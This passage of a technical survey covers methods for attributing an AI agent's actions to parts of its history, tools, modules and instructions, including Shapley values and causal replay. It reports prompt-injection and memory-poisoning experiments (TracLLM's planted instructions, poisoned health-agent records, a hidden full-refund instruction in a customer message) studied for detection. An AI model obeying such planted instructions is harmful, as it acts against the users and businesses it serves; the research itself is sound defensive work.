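As a compromise, the analyst can fix only the orderings they are sure about. The agent read the note before the order record, but neither affected the other's content. The shop could therefore average over both orderings of these two and always put the reasoning last. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that calculates asymmetric Shapley values from a partial ordering like this, though for models of tabular data.

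### From pieces to sentences

The second stage takes a piece with a large gain and scores each sentence $s$ in it. Let $H$ be the history up to and including that piece. The drop measures how much the action's log-probability falls without the sentence, and the hold compares the sentence alone with the whole of $H$:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid H) - \log p(a_T \mid H \setminus s)$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid H)$$

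The sentence's score is the sum of the two. Because $H$ stops at the chosen piece, it excludes the agent's later reasoning, which hides the note's influence when leave-one-out uses the full context.

Suppose the stored note has two sentences, one linking refunds for late parcels to high ratings and one giving the number of customers who replied. With the whole note, the probability of the refund is 0.60. The other probabilities here are illustrative.

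| Sentence | Refund without it | Refund with it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds earned high ratings | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.79 | −3.40 | −1.61 |
| Number of replies | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.18 | −5.70 | −5.52 |

The ratings sentence ranks first, and only the ranking matters. Both scores are negative because one sentence, without instructions or tool descriptions, seldom makes a tool call likely. The term for the whole of $H$ cancels in the sum, so the score is the log-probability with the sentence alone minus the log-probability with everything except the sentence.

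Drop and hold fail in different situations. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. If two passages both state the release date of a television series, removing either one changes little, so both have a small drop. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie, so both have a poor hold. Hold works in the first case and drop works in the second, so there is good reason to use both.

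### Nine runs and five annotators

Qian and colleagues tested the method on nine runs by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. They designed eight of the cases themselves and took the ninth from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. The same model produced the runs and calculated the scores.

In one case the agent plays a family's financial adviser with a strong preference for frugality. The user ignores its advice and buys an expensive gaming laptop, then reports that the laptop saved money and brought in $800 from freelance video editing. When the user later asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends buying it. The report about the laptop has the largest temporal gain, and the sentence about the $800 ranks first within that report. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent overgeneralised from a single success.

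The GAIA case is harder to interpret. The agent had to name the country linked to an article in a library catalogue, and it wrongly answered "Belarus". The most influential piece was the first page of search results, where the top sentences contained the title "Belarusian nation-building in times of war and revolution" and a language label, "BELARUSIAN". Nothing on the page showed that this was the right article. The attribution gives an engineer a place to start, but it doesn't show that the agent treated the page as evidence, because text that contains nearly the same word as the answer tends to raise the answer's probability either way.

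Some sentences in which the agent wrote that it still did not know the country also scored highly. Qian and colleagues take them as a sign that the agent was partly aware of the ambiguity. But a high score means that these sentences made "Belarus" more likely, which they may have done merely by mentioning a country or signalling that the search was about to end.

For a numerical test, five people marked the sentences in each high-scoring piece that they thought had contributed most to the action, and only sentences marked by all five counted as correct. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which a method's top sentence is one of these. Drop and hold together reached 0.944, while leave-one-out and ContextCite, which fits a simple model to random removals, both reached 0.833. A gradient method scored 0.700, but only on the shorter cases, because it ran out of memory on the long ones.

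These numbers are consistent with 17 and 15 correct answers out of 18, which would be a lead of two answers. The test also covered only the second stage, as Qian and colleagues did not compare the temporal gains with human labels.

Human labels show which sentences people consider a plausible reason for the action, but these may not be the sentences that influenced the model. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that cause a statement from those that support it. If a model misreads a fact, that fact causes the error without supporting it, and an annotator looking for support might overlook it. Requiring five people to agree makes this worse, because if even one of them overlooks a real influence, identifying it counts as a wrong answer.

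*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) provides evidence that the two standards can give different results. It introduces fast approximations to a large model's leave-one-out scores. On one set of questions, these approximations were closer to human labels than to the scores they were meant to approximate. Agreement with people is a useful check when the cause is fairly obvious, as with the chair, but removing the sentences and measuring the effect is a more direct test.

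### Faster searches through long texts

ContextCite adapts LIME to long contexts. Each sentence has an even chance of being missing from a copy, and the linear model predicts the log-odds of the original response. With $v_k$ for the $k$-th copy's list of ones and zeros, and $f(v_k)$ for the probability of the response given that copy, ContextCite solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_k \left(\ln\frac{f(v_k)}{1-f(v_k)} - b - w \cdot v_k\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

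Unlike LIME, it counts every copy equally. The penalty $\lambda$ sets most of the coefficients $w$ to exactly zero. Because only a few sentences usually matter, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences in one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

A linear model fits poorly when parts of the history can replace each other. For example, a model fitted without a penalty to the refund's four probabilities predicts a 0.41 chance of a refund with only the note, but the true chance is 0.60.

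AttriBoT keeps leave-one-out but makes it cheaper in four ways:

- **Caching:** reusing the computation on shared openings made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice.
- **Groups first:** it removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the highest scores and tests only their sentences.
- **A smaller model:** an 8-billion-parameter model calculates the scores for a 70-billion-parameter model's response. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.94.
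- **Pruning:** the small model discards most of the text, and the large model scores what remains.

Combinations of these were more than 300 times as fast as ordinary leave-one-out. For a 12,000-token history with 20 pieces of ten sentences each, leave-one-out by sentence requires the model to read about 2.4 million tokens. Removing whole pieces first, then keeping the two most influential and testing their sentences, reduces that to about 277,000. But leave-one-out's weakness with repeated information matters more here, because the program may discard both the note and the reasoning that repeats it before testing their sentences. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested AttriBoT on questions about documents, where such repetition may be less common than in an agent's history.

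TracLLM also searches by group but can score the groups with Shapley values, so it can detect texts that have an effect only in combination. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it starts with eight groups of 25, keeps the best five, splits each in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. That takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores. To calculate a Shapley score, it measures a group's contribution as groups are added in random orders, then averages only the largest 20% of the results, on the grounds that a text often matters only when the text it works with is already present. It also runs the search with leave-one-out and with each group scored alone, and keeps each passage's highest score from the three methods.

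Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM by planting malicious instructions in long documents, so they knew the cause without asking annotators. The table shows results for one set of documents, with the same instruction planted five times in each. Precision is the share of the five chosen passages that contained planted text.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 9 |
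| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 copies | 0.72 | 411 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |

Leave-one-out did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after each removal. Testing each passage alone, which is essentially the hold score, did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. But when the attack needed two texts, one stating Bob's favourite phrase and another telling the model to output it, testing passages alone found only 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

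In one experiment, Wang and colleagues put three poisoned records among 50 in the memory of an agent that works with health data. With the strongest attack, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 93% of cases. After they removed the five records that TracLLM ranked highest, the attack never succeeded.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do most of the work in advance. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, small units that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. Averaging over all heads gives unreliable attributions, so their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta$ for each head:

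$$\text{score of part } i = \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_h \times (\text{attention from the response to part } i \text{ in head } h)$$

To learn the coefficients $\theta$, AT2 removes random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and adjusts $\theta$ to predict the effects, which takes 64,000 runs of the model. Each later attribution takes less than half the time of a single run, and its quality was comparable to that of a ContextCite-style model fitted separately to each example. Compared with a method that needs 32 runs per explanation, AT2 saves computation after about 2,000 explanations. It also works on a model's own intermediate reasoning, which makes it promising for agents, but its tests did not include tool calls.

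### Larger tests on agent histories

Results on two benchmarks from 2026 were weaker than on the nine runs. For *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 runs and labelled one earlier piece in each as the root cause of a chosen action. A language model proposed the labels, and people reviewed them. Temporal gain ranked the labelled piece first in 37% of runs. The rate was 62% for actions that served the user's task, 34% for unsafe actions and 15% for refusals.

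Some of these misses may be due to the labels, which are also judgements about causes and allow only one root cause per run. Refusals may also be difficult because a model can word them in many ways, so the log-probability of any one refusal depends heavily on its phrasing. Long messages cause the same problem when scoring a tool call.

In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that one ranking per action is not enough. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, a policy may explain the cancellation while the customer's first message explains the booking number. Their benchmark therefore has 1,396 questions, each about one aspect of an action, such as the policy behind it or the source of a value.

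For a question about the booking number, the method describes an alternative action that does not commit to that number, and has a small open model choose between the real action and the alternative. The gradient of that choice gives each token a score, and the method raises the scores of tokens related to the question. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first, for 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1.

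| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| PrefixDelta | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Question-based gradient | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The new method was the fastest, taking 2 to 3 seconds per question compared with 6 to 16 for the others. It was also the most accurate with two of the three small models. But it had an advantage because the other methods did not use the question.

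PrefixDelta appears to be the same method as temporal gain. With Granite, it almost never ranked the right piece first, but it ranked it in the top three 42% of the time. This may be because the opening instructions always ranked first, since almost any action becomes more likely once the model has been given its task. Anyone who uses temporal gain should probably include the instructions and tool descriptions from the start and score only what comes after them.

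None of these small models produced the agent's actions. Liu and colleagues state that their results describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish what happened inside the agent's own model.

### Cost and access

The table estimates the cost of explaining one action after the 12,000-token history described above, with 20 pieces and 200 sentences.

| Method | Model runs | Access needed |
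|---|---|---|
| Temporal gain, then drop and hold in two pieces | 60, many of them short | Log-probabilities |
| Leave-one-out, every sentence | 201 | Log-probabilities |
| AttriBoT, groups first, two pieces kept | 42, half of them short | Log-probabilities, from the same model or a smaller relative |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Log-probabilities |
| TracLLM, top 5 sentences, 20 orders | About 1,300, shorter each round | Log-probabilities, or generated text for a hosted model |
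| AT2 | Less than 1, after 64,000 for training | The model's internal attention |
| Question-based gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward | Only the recorded run and a small open model |

If the shop has log-probabilities, it can calculate both temporal gains and leave-one-out scores for all 20 pieces with about 40 runs. The note would stand out, with a gain of 2.48 but a leave-one-out score of 0.02. This gap suggests that the note made the refund much more likely when the agent read it, and that later text now has the same effect. The shop could re-run the agent without the note to find out whether that later text would have appeared anyway.

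## Measuring what each tool, module or instruction contributes

The shop could prevent unwanted refunds by deleting the note from storage. It could also remove the refund tool, rewrite the agent's instructions or use a better model for part of the work. To compare these options, it needs scores for the parts of the agent itself.

### New runs for every coalition

The parts can be tools, written instructions or modules. (A module is a piece of the agent's program with its own job, such as planning, and often makes its own calls to a language model.) A coalition is then a version of the agent that has only some of these parts. Its value is usually its success rate on a set of tasks:

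$$v(S) = \frac{1}{MJ}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} y_{m,j}(S)$$

The agent attempts each of $M$ tasks $J$ times with each coalition $S$, and $y_{m,j}(S)$ is 1 if attempt $j$ at task $m$ succeeds. Each coalition needs new runs, as with any question about outcomes.

Suppose the shop simulates the tools and writes test conversations in which customers ask about a late parcel. The agent can always look up orders and send replies, but the shop switches the stored notes and the refund tool on and off. The success rates are illustrative.

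| Also available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Notes | 0.80 |
| Refund tool | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The Shapley values are −0.09 for the notes and −0.11 for the refund tool, which add up to the fall from 0.80 to 0.60. But the notes do no harm on their own and the refund tool does little, so removing either one would fix most of the problem. You can't tell this from the two scores alone.

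Success rates are also noisy. If each rate comes from 200 runs, the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is clearly real, because its standard error is about 0.045. Separating 0.80 from 0.78 by two standard errors would take about 3,300 runs of each version. *YouRA* (2026) describes a research agent whose scores fell significantly when its developers removed any one of four components. They compared the versions on 30 combinations of model and task, too few to tell which component mattered most.

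### Agents that fail without a part

Zhu and colleagues argue that Shapley values can't meaningfully divide credit among an agent's modules, because perception, planning, reasoning and tool execution depend on one another. An agent without perception, for example, has nothing to plan from. Most coalitions of modules are therefore either undefined or certain to fail.

Shapley values can still be calculated when some coalitions always fail, because those coalitions have a value of 0, but the scores become less useful. For example, an agent might have three essential modules and an optional memory that raises the success rate from 0.6 to 0.8. Of its 16 coalitions, 14 always fail. The memory helps only when it is added last, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.05, although removing it would lower the success rate by 0.20. The essential modules get 0.25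 each, and their scores would be equal even if one of them worked much worse than the others.

Coalitions with no defined value are a bigger obstacle, because the formula requires a value for every coalition. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by replacing modules instead of removing them. Its benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. When a module counts as absent, a small open model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, takes over its work from the model under test. All 16 coalitions are therefore complete agents that can attempt every task.

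The scores therefore add up to the agent's gain over one that runs entirely on Llama3-8B, and each score measures the tested model against that substitute. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on four of the seven kinds of task.

| Tasks | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands | +0.078 | +0.458 | +0.071 | −0.008 | +0.598 |
| Formal proofs | +0.012 | +0.057 | +0.660 | +0.069 | +0.798 |
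| Mathematics | +0.038 | +0.131 | +0.442 | +0.042 | +0.654 |
| Ordering tickets | +0.003 | +0.186 | +0.217 | +0.024 | +0.429 |

For formal proofs, most of the gain comes from the action module. Llama3-8B solved only 5% of these tasks by itself, and it may have been furthest behind Claude at writing valid proof steps. The result therefore doesn't show that action matters more than planning in general.

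Every version of the agent used either Llama or Claude for reflection, so the low reflection scores show only that switching from Llama to Claude for this step did little to improve success. They don't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that reflection itself has a limited practical effect on success. An agent with no reflection might do much worse, or just as well.

A negative score isn't a reason to remove the module either. On ticket ordering, the action module scored −0.275 with Llama3-70B because the agent did worse when that model chose the actions than when the 8B model did.

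Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama3-8B as the substitute, to see how much that choice mattered. The scores changed, but the ranking of the tested models was fairly stable for some modules. The share of model pairs that kept their order was 92% for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Chance alone would give 50%.

The researchers also used the scores to build mixed agents, choosing for each module the model with the highest Shapley value. The mixed agents beat the best single-model agent on four of the seven kinds of task and equalled it on two. On the seventh, mathematics, the mixed agent solved 83.8% of problems, while an agent that used only Qwen2.5-32B solved 86.6%. Each module's score comes from tests alongside modules from its own model or from Llama3-8B, so it may not predict how well the module works with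 modules from other models.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose two kinds of substitute for a missing agent in a team but have not tested either. One does nothing, and the other is a fixed reference model that takes the missing agent's turns. For the shop, replacing the planner with one that does nothing would show whether the agent needs a planner at all. Replacing it with a cheaper model would show whether a better planner is worth the extra cost.

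### Which tool shaped an answer

It is easier to leave out a tool than a module, because an agent with fewer tools usually still produces an answer. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, uses this to score tools for a single prompt. As in TokenSHAP, the value of a coalition is the similarity between two answers, here the answer with only those tools, $r_S$, and the answer with all the tools, $r_T$:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{sim}(r_S, r_T)$$

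A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

Horovicz tested AgentSHAP with GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from API-Bank, a benchmark of working tools. They included a calculator, a stock-price service and a Wikipedia search, but none of the tests whose size she reports used all eight. In a test with three tools, the one the benchmark expected always ranked first. When she added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a hotel booking service, the expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts (86%). Its average score was 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools. The expected tool also ranked first 86% of the time in a test with six tools and three subject areas.

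These scores measure how much a tool changed the answer, which may be unrelated to whether the tool improved it. In the shop's example, the agent with all its tools tells the customer about a refund. Without the refund tool, it might say where the parcel is, which is what the customer wanted to know. The two answers are very different, so the refund tool would get a high positive score, even though its Shapley value for success is −0.11. If the answer given with all the tools is wrong, the tool that caused the error may well rank first.

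One of Horovicz's own results is puzzling. For the prompt "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. But GPT-4o-mini should be able to work out 33 without a calculator, and two answers of 33 should be similar. The paper doesn't include the answers, so the ones given with and without the calculator could differ only in wording or format.

Horovicz also checked the scores by removing tools. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring one. But AgentSHAP starts its scoring by removing each tool in turn and measuring this same similarity, so the check largely repeats that step. Measuring whether the answers were still correct would have been a more independent test.

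The comparison with the expected tools is more independent, because those labels come from the benchmark. It is also an easy test, since each prompt has one obvious tool. Checking a log of the agent's tool calls might have identified the same tools without any extra runs.

### Keeping the number of runs down

AgentSHAP tests each tool's removal and then a fixed share $\rho$ of the remaining coalitions, so the number of runs for $n$ tools is about

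$$n + \rho\,(2^n - n - 1)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, eight tools need about 130 runs and twenty need about 524,000, because the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of tools.

Sampling random orders, as Captum does, avoids this growth, because 25 orders of 20 tools need only about 500 coalitions. The precision depends mainly on the number of orders. If a tool's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 25 orders give a standard error of 0.04, whether the agent has five tools or fifty. (Noise in the success rates adds to that.)

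SHAP has a routine that goes through each random order of the tools forwards and then backwards. If the tools interact only in pairs, one such pass gives the exact Shapley values. The joint effect of a pair goes to whichever tool is added second, and reversing the order swaps which tool that is, so each gets half. For 20 tools, a pass takes only 40 different coalitions. According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer*, the scores also add up exactly, however few orders the user runs. The shop could use this routine with a zero-or-one function like the earlier one for context segments, and have it return the success rate on the test tasks.

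The number of tasks multiplies all these figures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, give an example for an agent's written instructions. With 50 parts, 40 tasks, ten orders and two ways of removing text, they would need

$$2 \times 10 \times 51 \times 40 = 40{,}800 \text{ runs}$$

SkillSV reduces the number of runs in two ways. First, for each order, it draws eight of the 40 tasks and tests every coalition in that order on those eight. Differences in difficulty between tasks then mostly cancel out when it subtracts one success rate from the next. Second, it stops running an order once the success rate is within a set distance of the full version's, and gives the remaining parts a contribution of zero for that order. If a fifth of the coalitions still have to be run, SkillSV's formula gives 1,856 runs. However, a helpful part and a harmful part late in the order could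 cancel out, and SkillSV would then miss both.

When an agent has only a few parts, an experimental design can require even fewer runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components with eight of the 16 possible combinations, namely those with none, two or all four components. A component's main effect is the average success with it minus the average without it. In this design, interactions between two components don't distort the main effects, but one pair's interaction can't be separated from that of the other two components. The design also leaves out every combination of three components, so the researchers had to add the one that the main effects predicted would do best.

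Main effects differ slightly from Shapley values because they count every combination equally, while Shapley values weight combinations by size.

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) try to avoid rerunning the agents by having a language model trace each point in the team's final answer back through one recorded run. If a point rests on evidence from one agent and a conclusion by another, the two share the credit. On medical questions with a team of three agents, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every coalition, and the two methods' rankings agreed fairly well (a Kendall correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings).

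The recorded run shows which agent supplied a fact, but not whether another agent would have supplied it if the first had not. In other tests, Jiang and colleagues found that some agents contributed little to the content of the answer but did a lot of damage when they failed.

### Interactions that one score per part hides

An agent with five parts has 32 coalitions, so the analyst can test them all. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every coalition of five blocks of text in an agent's instructions. The blocks covered planning, the agent's tools, keeping track of what it had learned, the format for its reasoning, and reviewing each step. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B and answered 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

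| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The HotpotQA values are in units of F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The GSM8K values are in units of accuracy.

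Tool use dominates partly because its block of text also explains how to submit an answer. Versions without it had no proper way to finish, and they averaged 0.043 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.204 for versions with it. Zhu and colleagues' objection applies here on a small scale, because half the coalitions were barely working agents.

On GSM8K, the agent scored highest (0.43) with only tools, reasoning and reflection. Adding memory made almost no difference (0.42), but adding planning as well, which completed the five-component agent, lowered the score to 0.24. Removing planning from the full agent would therefore raise its score by 0.18, about three times the size of planning's Shapley value (−0.057). On HotpotQA, removing planning from the full agent would raise the score by only 0.003, although its Shapley value is −0.029. Leave-one-out, which measures the effect of removing one component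 from the full agent, is therefore more useful than Shapley values for deciding what to remove from an existing agent.

Reasoning and reflection on HotpotQA show how a score can hide changes of sign:

| Components | F1, main run | F1, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |

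In the main run, each component lowered the score when it joined the tools alone but raised it when the other was already there. If their effects were independent, the version with all three would have scored 0.145. The interaction is the difference between that and the actual score:

$$0.271 - 0.217 - 0.212 + 0.284 = 0.126$$

Without tools, the same calculation gives −0.048, so reasoning and reflection helped each other only when the agent had tools. The five Shapley values alone don't show this, so when there are few parts, it is better to print the success rate of every coalition next to the scores.

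Ten runs with different random seeds show why such patterns should be interpreted cautiously. The same interaction shrinks from 0.126 to 0.045 when calculated from the runs' averages. Liu treats the interaction among the three components as exploratory, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352. The advantage of tools alone over all five components was more robust, with scores of 0.233 for tools alone and 0.177 for all five.

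Liu also warns against building an agent by adding one component at a time and stopping when no addition helps. This method can fail when two components help only together, but Liu's GSM8K example doesn't demonstrate that. Liu says the method would stop at tools alone, with an accuracy of 0.22, but in the paper's results, adding reflection to the tools raises accuracy to 0.33, and then adding reasoning gives the best version.

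The harm from extra components was smaller in stronger models. With Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to the tools raised the HotpotQA score by 0.072, whereas with the 8B model it had lowered the score by the same amount. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tools alone scored 0.396 and all five components scored 0.398. A developer should therefore recalculate the scores after changing the model, and probably after rewording the instructions too. When Liu paraphrased the blocks, tools alone still beat all five components, but the ranking of the versions changed considerably.

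### Scoring the steps of written instructions

Many agents read a skill, a file of instructions for one kind of task. For example, a skill for writing job offers might explain how to fill in a template and which errors to check for. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps in such files by deleting some steps, leaving the others unchanged and in order, and measuring the agent's success rate.

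They calculated exact Shapley values for three skills with nine, ten and eleven steps, which took 512, 1,024 and 2,048 variants. The agent attempted the same three tasks with each variant, so each variant's success rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Their sampling method aims to get close to the exact values with fewer variants. It first tests the full skill, the empty one, each step alone and the skill without each step. It then chooses variants that differ by one step from many that it has already tested, because each such pair gives another measurement of a step's contribution. To decide where more measurements would help most, it calculates a priority for each step $i$ and each number $k$ of other steps present:

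$$a_{i,k} = \frac{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{i,k} + \epsilon}}{\sqrt{m_{i,k} + 1}}$$

$m_{i,k}$ is the number of measurements so far, $\hat\sigma^2_{i,k}$ is their variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The priority is high when the measurements vary widely or are few.

For a ten-step skill, the method got 206 measurements from 99 variants, while random orders gave 115 different ones from the same number of variants. With 243 to 363 variants per skill, its estimates were closer to the exact values than those from four other sampling methods. The estimates are biased because the method doesn't choose variants at random, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for ranking steps, not for precise scores.

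To check that the exact Shapley values were meaningful, they removed the highest-ranked steps and measured the success rate. It fell faster than when they removed steps ranked by leave-one-out or by testing each step alone. However, as with AgentSHAP, this check reused the evidence behind the scores, because the success rates were averages over variants already used to compute the Shapley values. New tasks would have tested the rankings better.

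The individual scores suggest how to write better instructions. In a skill for repairing factory schedules, one high-scoring step (+0.116) told the agent when to consider moving a job to another machine. In the skill for offer letters, a sentence about why Word splits placeholders scored −0.019. Liu and colleagues conclude that useful steps connect a situation to an action, while background facts often add little. They also note that removing one step from a tightly linked procedure can make the whole procedure fail, so a step may score high only because later steps depend on it.

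Li and colleagues' SkillSV handles such dependencies by adding a part only when everything it needs is already present, much like the partial orderings in asymmetric Shapley values. If an instruction refers to a script, SkillSV never tests the instruction without the script. This is another way to avoid undefined coalitions, and it needs no substitute. For the shop, it would mean never testing a rule about refunds in an agent that has no refund tool.

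SkillSV also separates the effect of an instruction's content from the effect of its length. It tests each part by deleting it and, separately, by replacing it with neutral text of the same length. If a rule adds 0.05 compared with the neutral text but only 0.01 compared with deletion, its length subtracts 0.04, and the shop should shorten the rule instead of deleting it. This assumes that the neutral text has no effect beyond that of its length.

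On artificial skills with known effects, SkillSV correctly credited two interchangeable instructions and two that worked only together. Leave-one-out gave each interchangeable instruction zero credit and counted the other pair's value twice, once for each instruction.

Li and colleagues then had an editor use the scores to shorten real skills for four benchmarks. On average, the shortened skills kept 69% of the text, and the success rate on separate tasks fell by 1.3 percentage points. The researchers call this lossless because none of the four changes was statistically significant. But the tests were small, and even the most precise of the four results is compatible with a loss of five percentage points.

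## Finding the step that caused an outcome by re-running the agent

Success rates over a set of tasks show which parts of an agent help in general. When a customer complains about one run, the shop may want to know which step made it fail. If the record of that run is complete enough to restart the agent from any step, the shop can find out by experiment.

### Redrawing one step

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah treats a run as a causal model, in which each context, action and result can affect everything after it. A rule chosen by the user gives each finished run an outcome score between 0 and 1. Shah defines five interventions that the analyst can make before letting the agent continue:

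| Intervention | Example from the refund run |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action | Have the same model choose again at step 4 |
| Force an action | Make the agent send a reply at step 4 |
| Replace a result | Return an empty note at step 1 |
| Edit the context | Add a rule against unrequested refunds before step 3 |
| Change the model | Have a different model take over from step 3 |

Redrawing does most of the work. To score step $k$ of a failed run, the program keeps the recorded steps before $k$, has the model choose again at $k$ and lets the agent run to the end. It repeats this $K$ times. With $b_j = 1$ if continuation $j$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, the effect of the step is

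$$\text{effect}(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} b_j$$

which is the share of continuations that escape the failure. Shah reports a Wilson interval for the failure rate, which still makes sense at the extremes. If none of 50 continuations fails, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.07, whereas the usual formula would give an interval of zero width. A bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the continuations, shows the uncertainty in the effect.

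For the refund run, suppose that any refund counts as a failure and that the agent always reads the note and looks up the order. The earlier probabilities then give these rates:

| Change | Refund rate |
|---|---|
| Redraw step 1, 2 or 3 | 0.885 |
| Redraw step 4 | 0.900 |
| Return an empty note at step 1 | 0.133 |

Redrawing hardly helps at any step, because the agent would nearly always do the same thing again. The refund resulted from a note that the agent reads every time, not from chance, and the shop can see the note's effect only by replacing the note.

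Mahale therefore recommends reading each effect next to a change rate, or how often redrawing the step produced a different action. The change rate at step 1 is zero, so redrawing that step doesn't test whether reading the note mattered.

### Why early steps look responsible

Suppose a three-step run fails only if step 2 goes wrong, which happens 30% of the time. If the program redraws step 1 of a failed run, 70% of the continuations succeed even though step 1 is irrelevant, because the agent also has to choose again at step 2. Redrawing step 2 itself gives the same 70% success rate. Redrawing step 3 leaves the error in place, so every continuation fails.

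Shah's solution is to take the latest step whose effect has an interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this the "point of commitment", the last step at which choosing again can still make the run succeed. Here the rule picks step 2, which is correct. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step run whose middle step was decisive, and it identified that step. In a demonstration, a customer's message contained a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looked up the order, decided to refund, issued the refund and confirmed it. The rule identified the decision to refund, rather than the payment, as the point of commitment.

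The rule ignores the size of an effect, so its result can depend on the number of continuations. In the shop's run, five escapes in 50 redraws of step 4 would give a bootstrap interval that excludes zero, so the rule would select step 4. Two escapes in 20 redraws is the same rate, but the interval would include zero. With enough continuations, the rule would select a late step with even a 1% chance of escape over an earlier one with a 70% chance. The shop could avoid this by setting a minimum effect size beforehand.

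### Failures that need two errors

Suppose an agent sends a wrong refund only if it misreads the order and later skips a check. When resampled, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other. In the recorded run, both went wrong.

| Steps kept as recorded | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Misreading | 0.30 |
| Skipped check | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing only one step while the other stays wrong lowers it by 0.70, so the two separate effects add up to 1.40, which is more than the total. This happens because each step gets full credit for the combination, as in the leave-one-out loan example.

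The effect of the misreading is 0.70 if the check remains skipped. If the agent continues freely after the redraw, it may also perform the check, so the effect rises to 0.91 and the sum to 1.61. The latest-step rule identifies only the skipped check, although both errors were necessary for the failure.

Shapley values divide the credit evenly. A coalition is now a set of steps that keep their recorded actions, and its value is the failure rate. Each error contributes 0.21 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second:

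$$\phi = \frac{(0.30 - 0.09) + (1.00 - 0.30)}{2} = 0.455$$

For a failure of this kind, Shah's program estimated scores of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and near zero for a third, irrelevant step. The three estimates added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91.

The program measures each coalition again every time it comes up, because the values are noisy rates from a limited number of runs. Reusing one estimate in several orders would make a step's contributions look more consistent than they are, and the interval would be too narrow. Stopping an order early, as SkillSV does, could miss a decisive late step, so Shah avoids that too.

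The latest-step rule can also mislead when either error is enough to cause the failure. Redrawing only the check never helps, because the misreading remains. Redrawing the misreading means the check is redrawn too, and 49% of continuations succeed. The rule therefore assigns all the blame to the misreading, although skipping the check would have caused the failure by itself. The Shapley values are equal, at 0.245 for each step.

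### Fresh or recorded randomness

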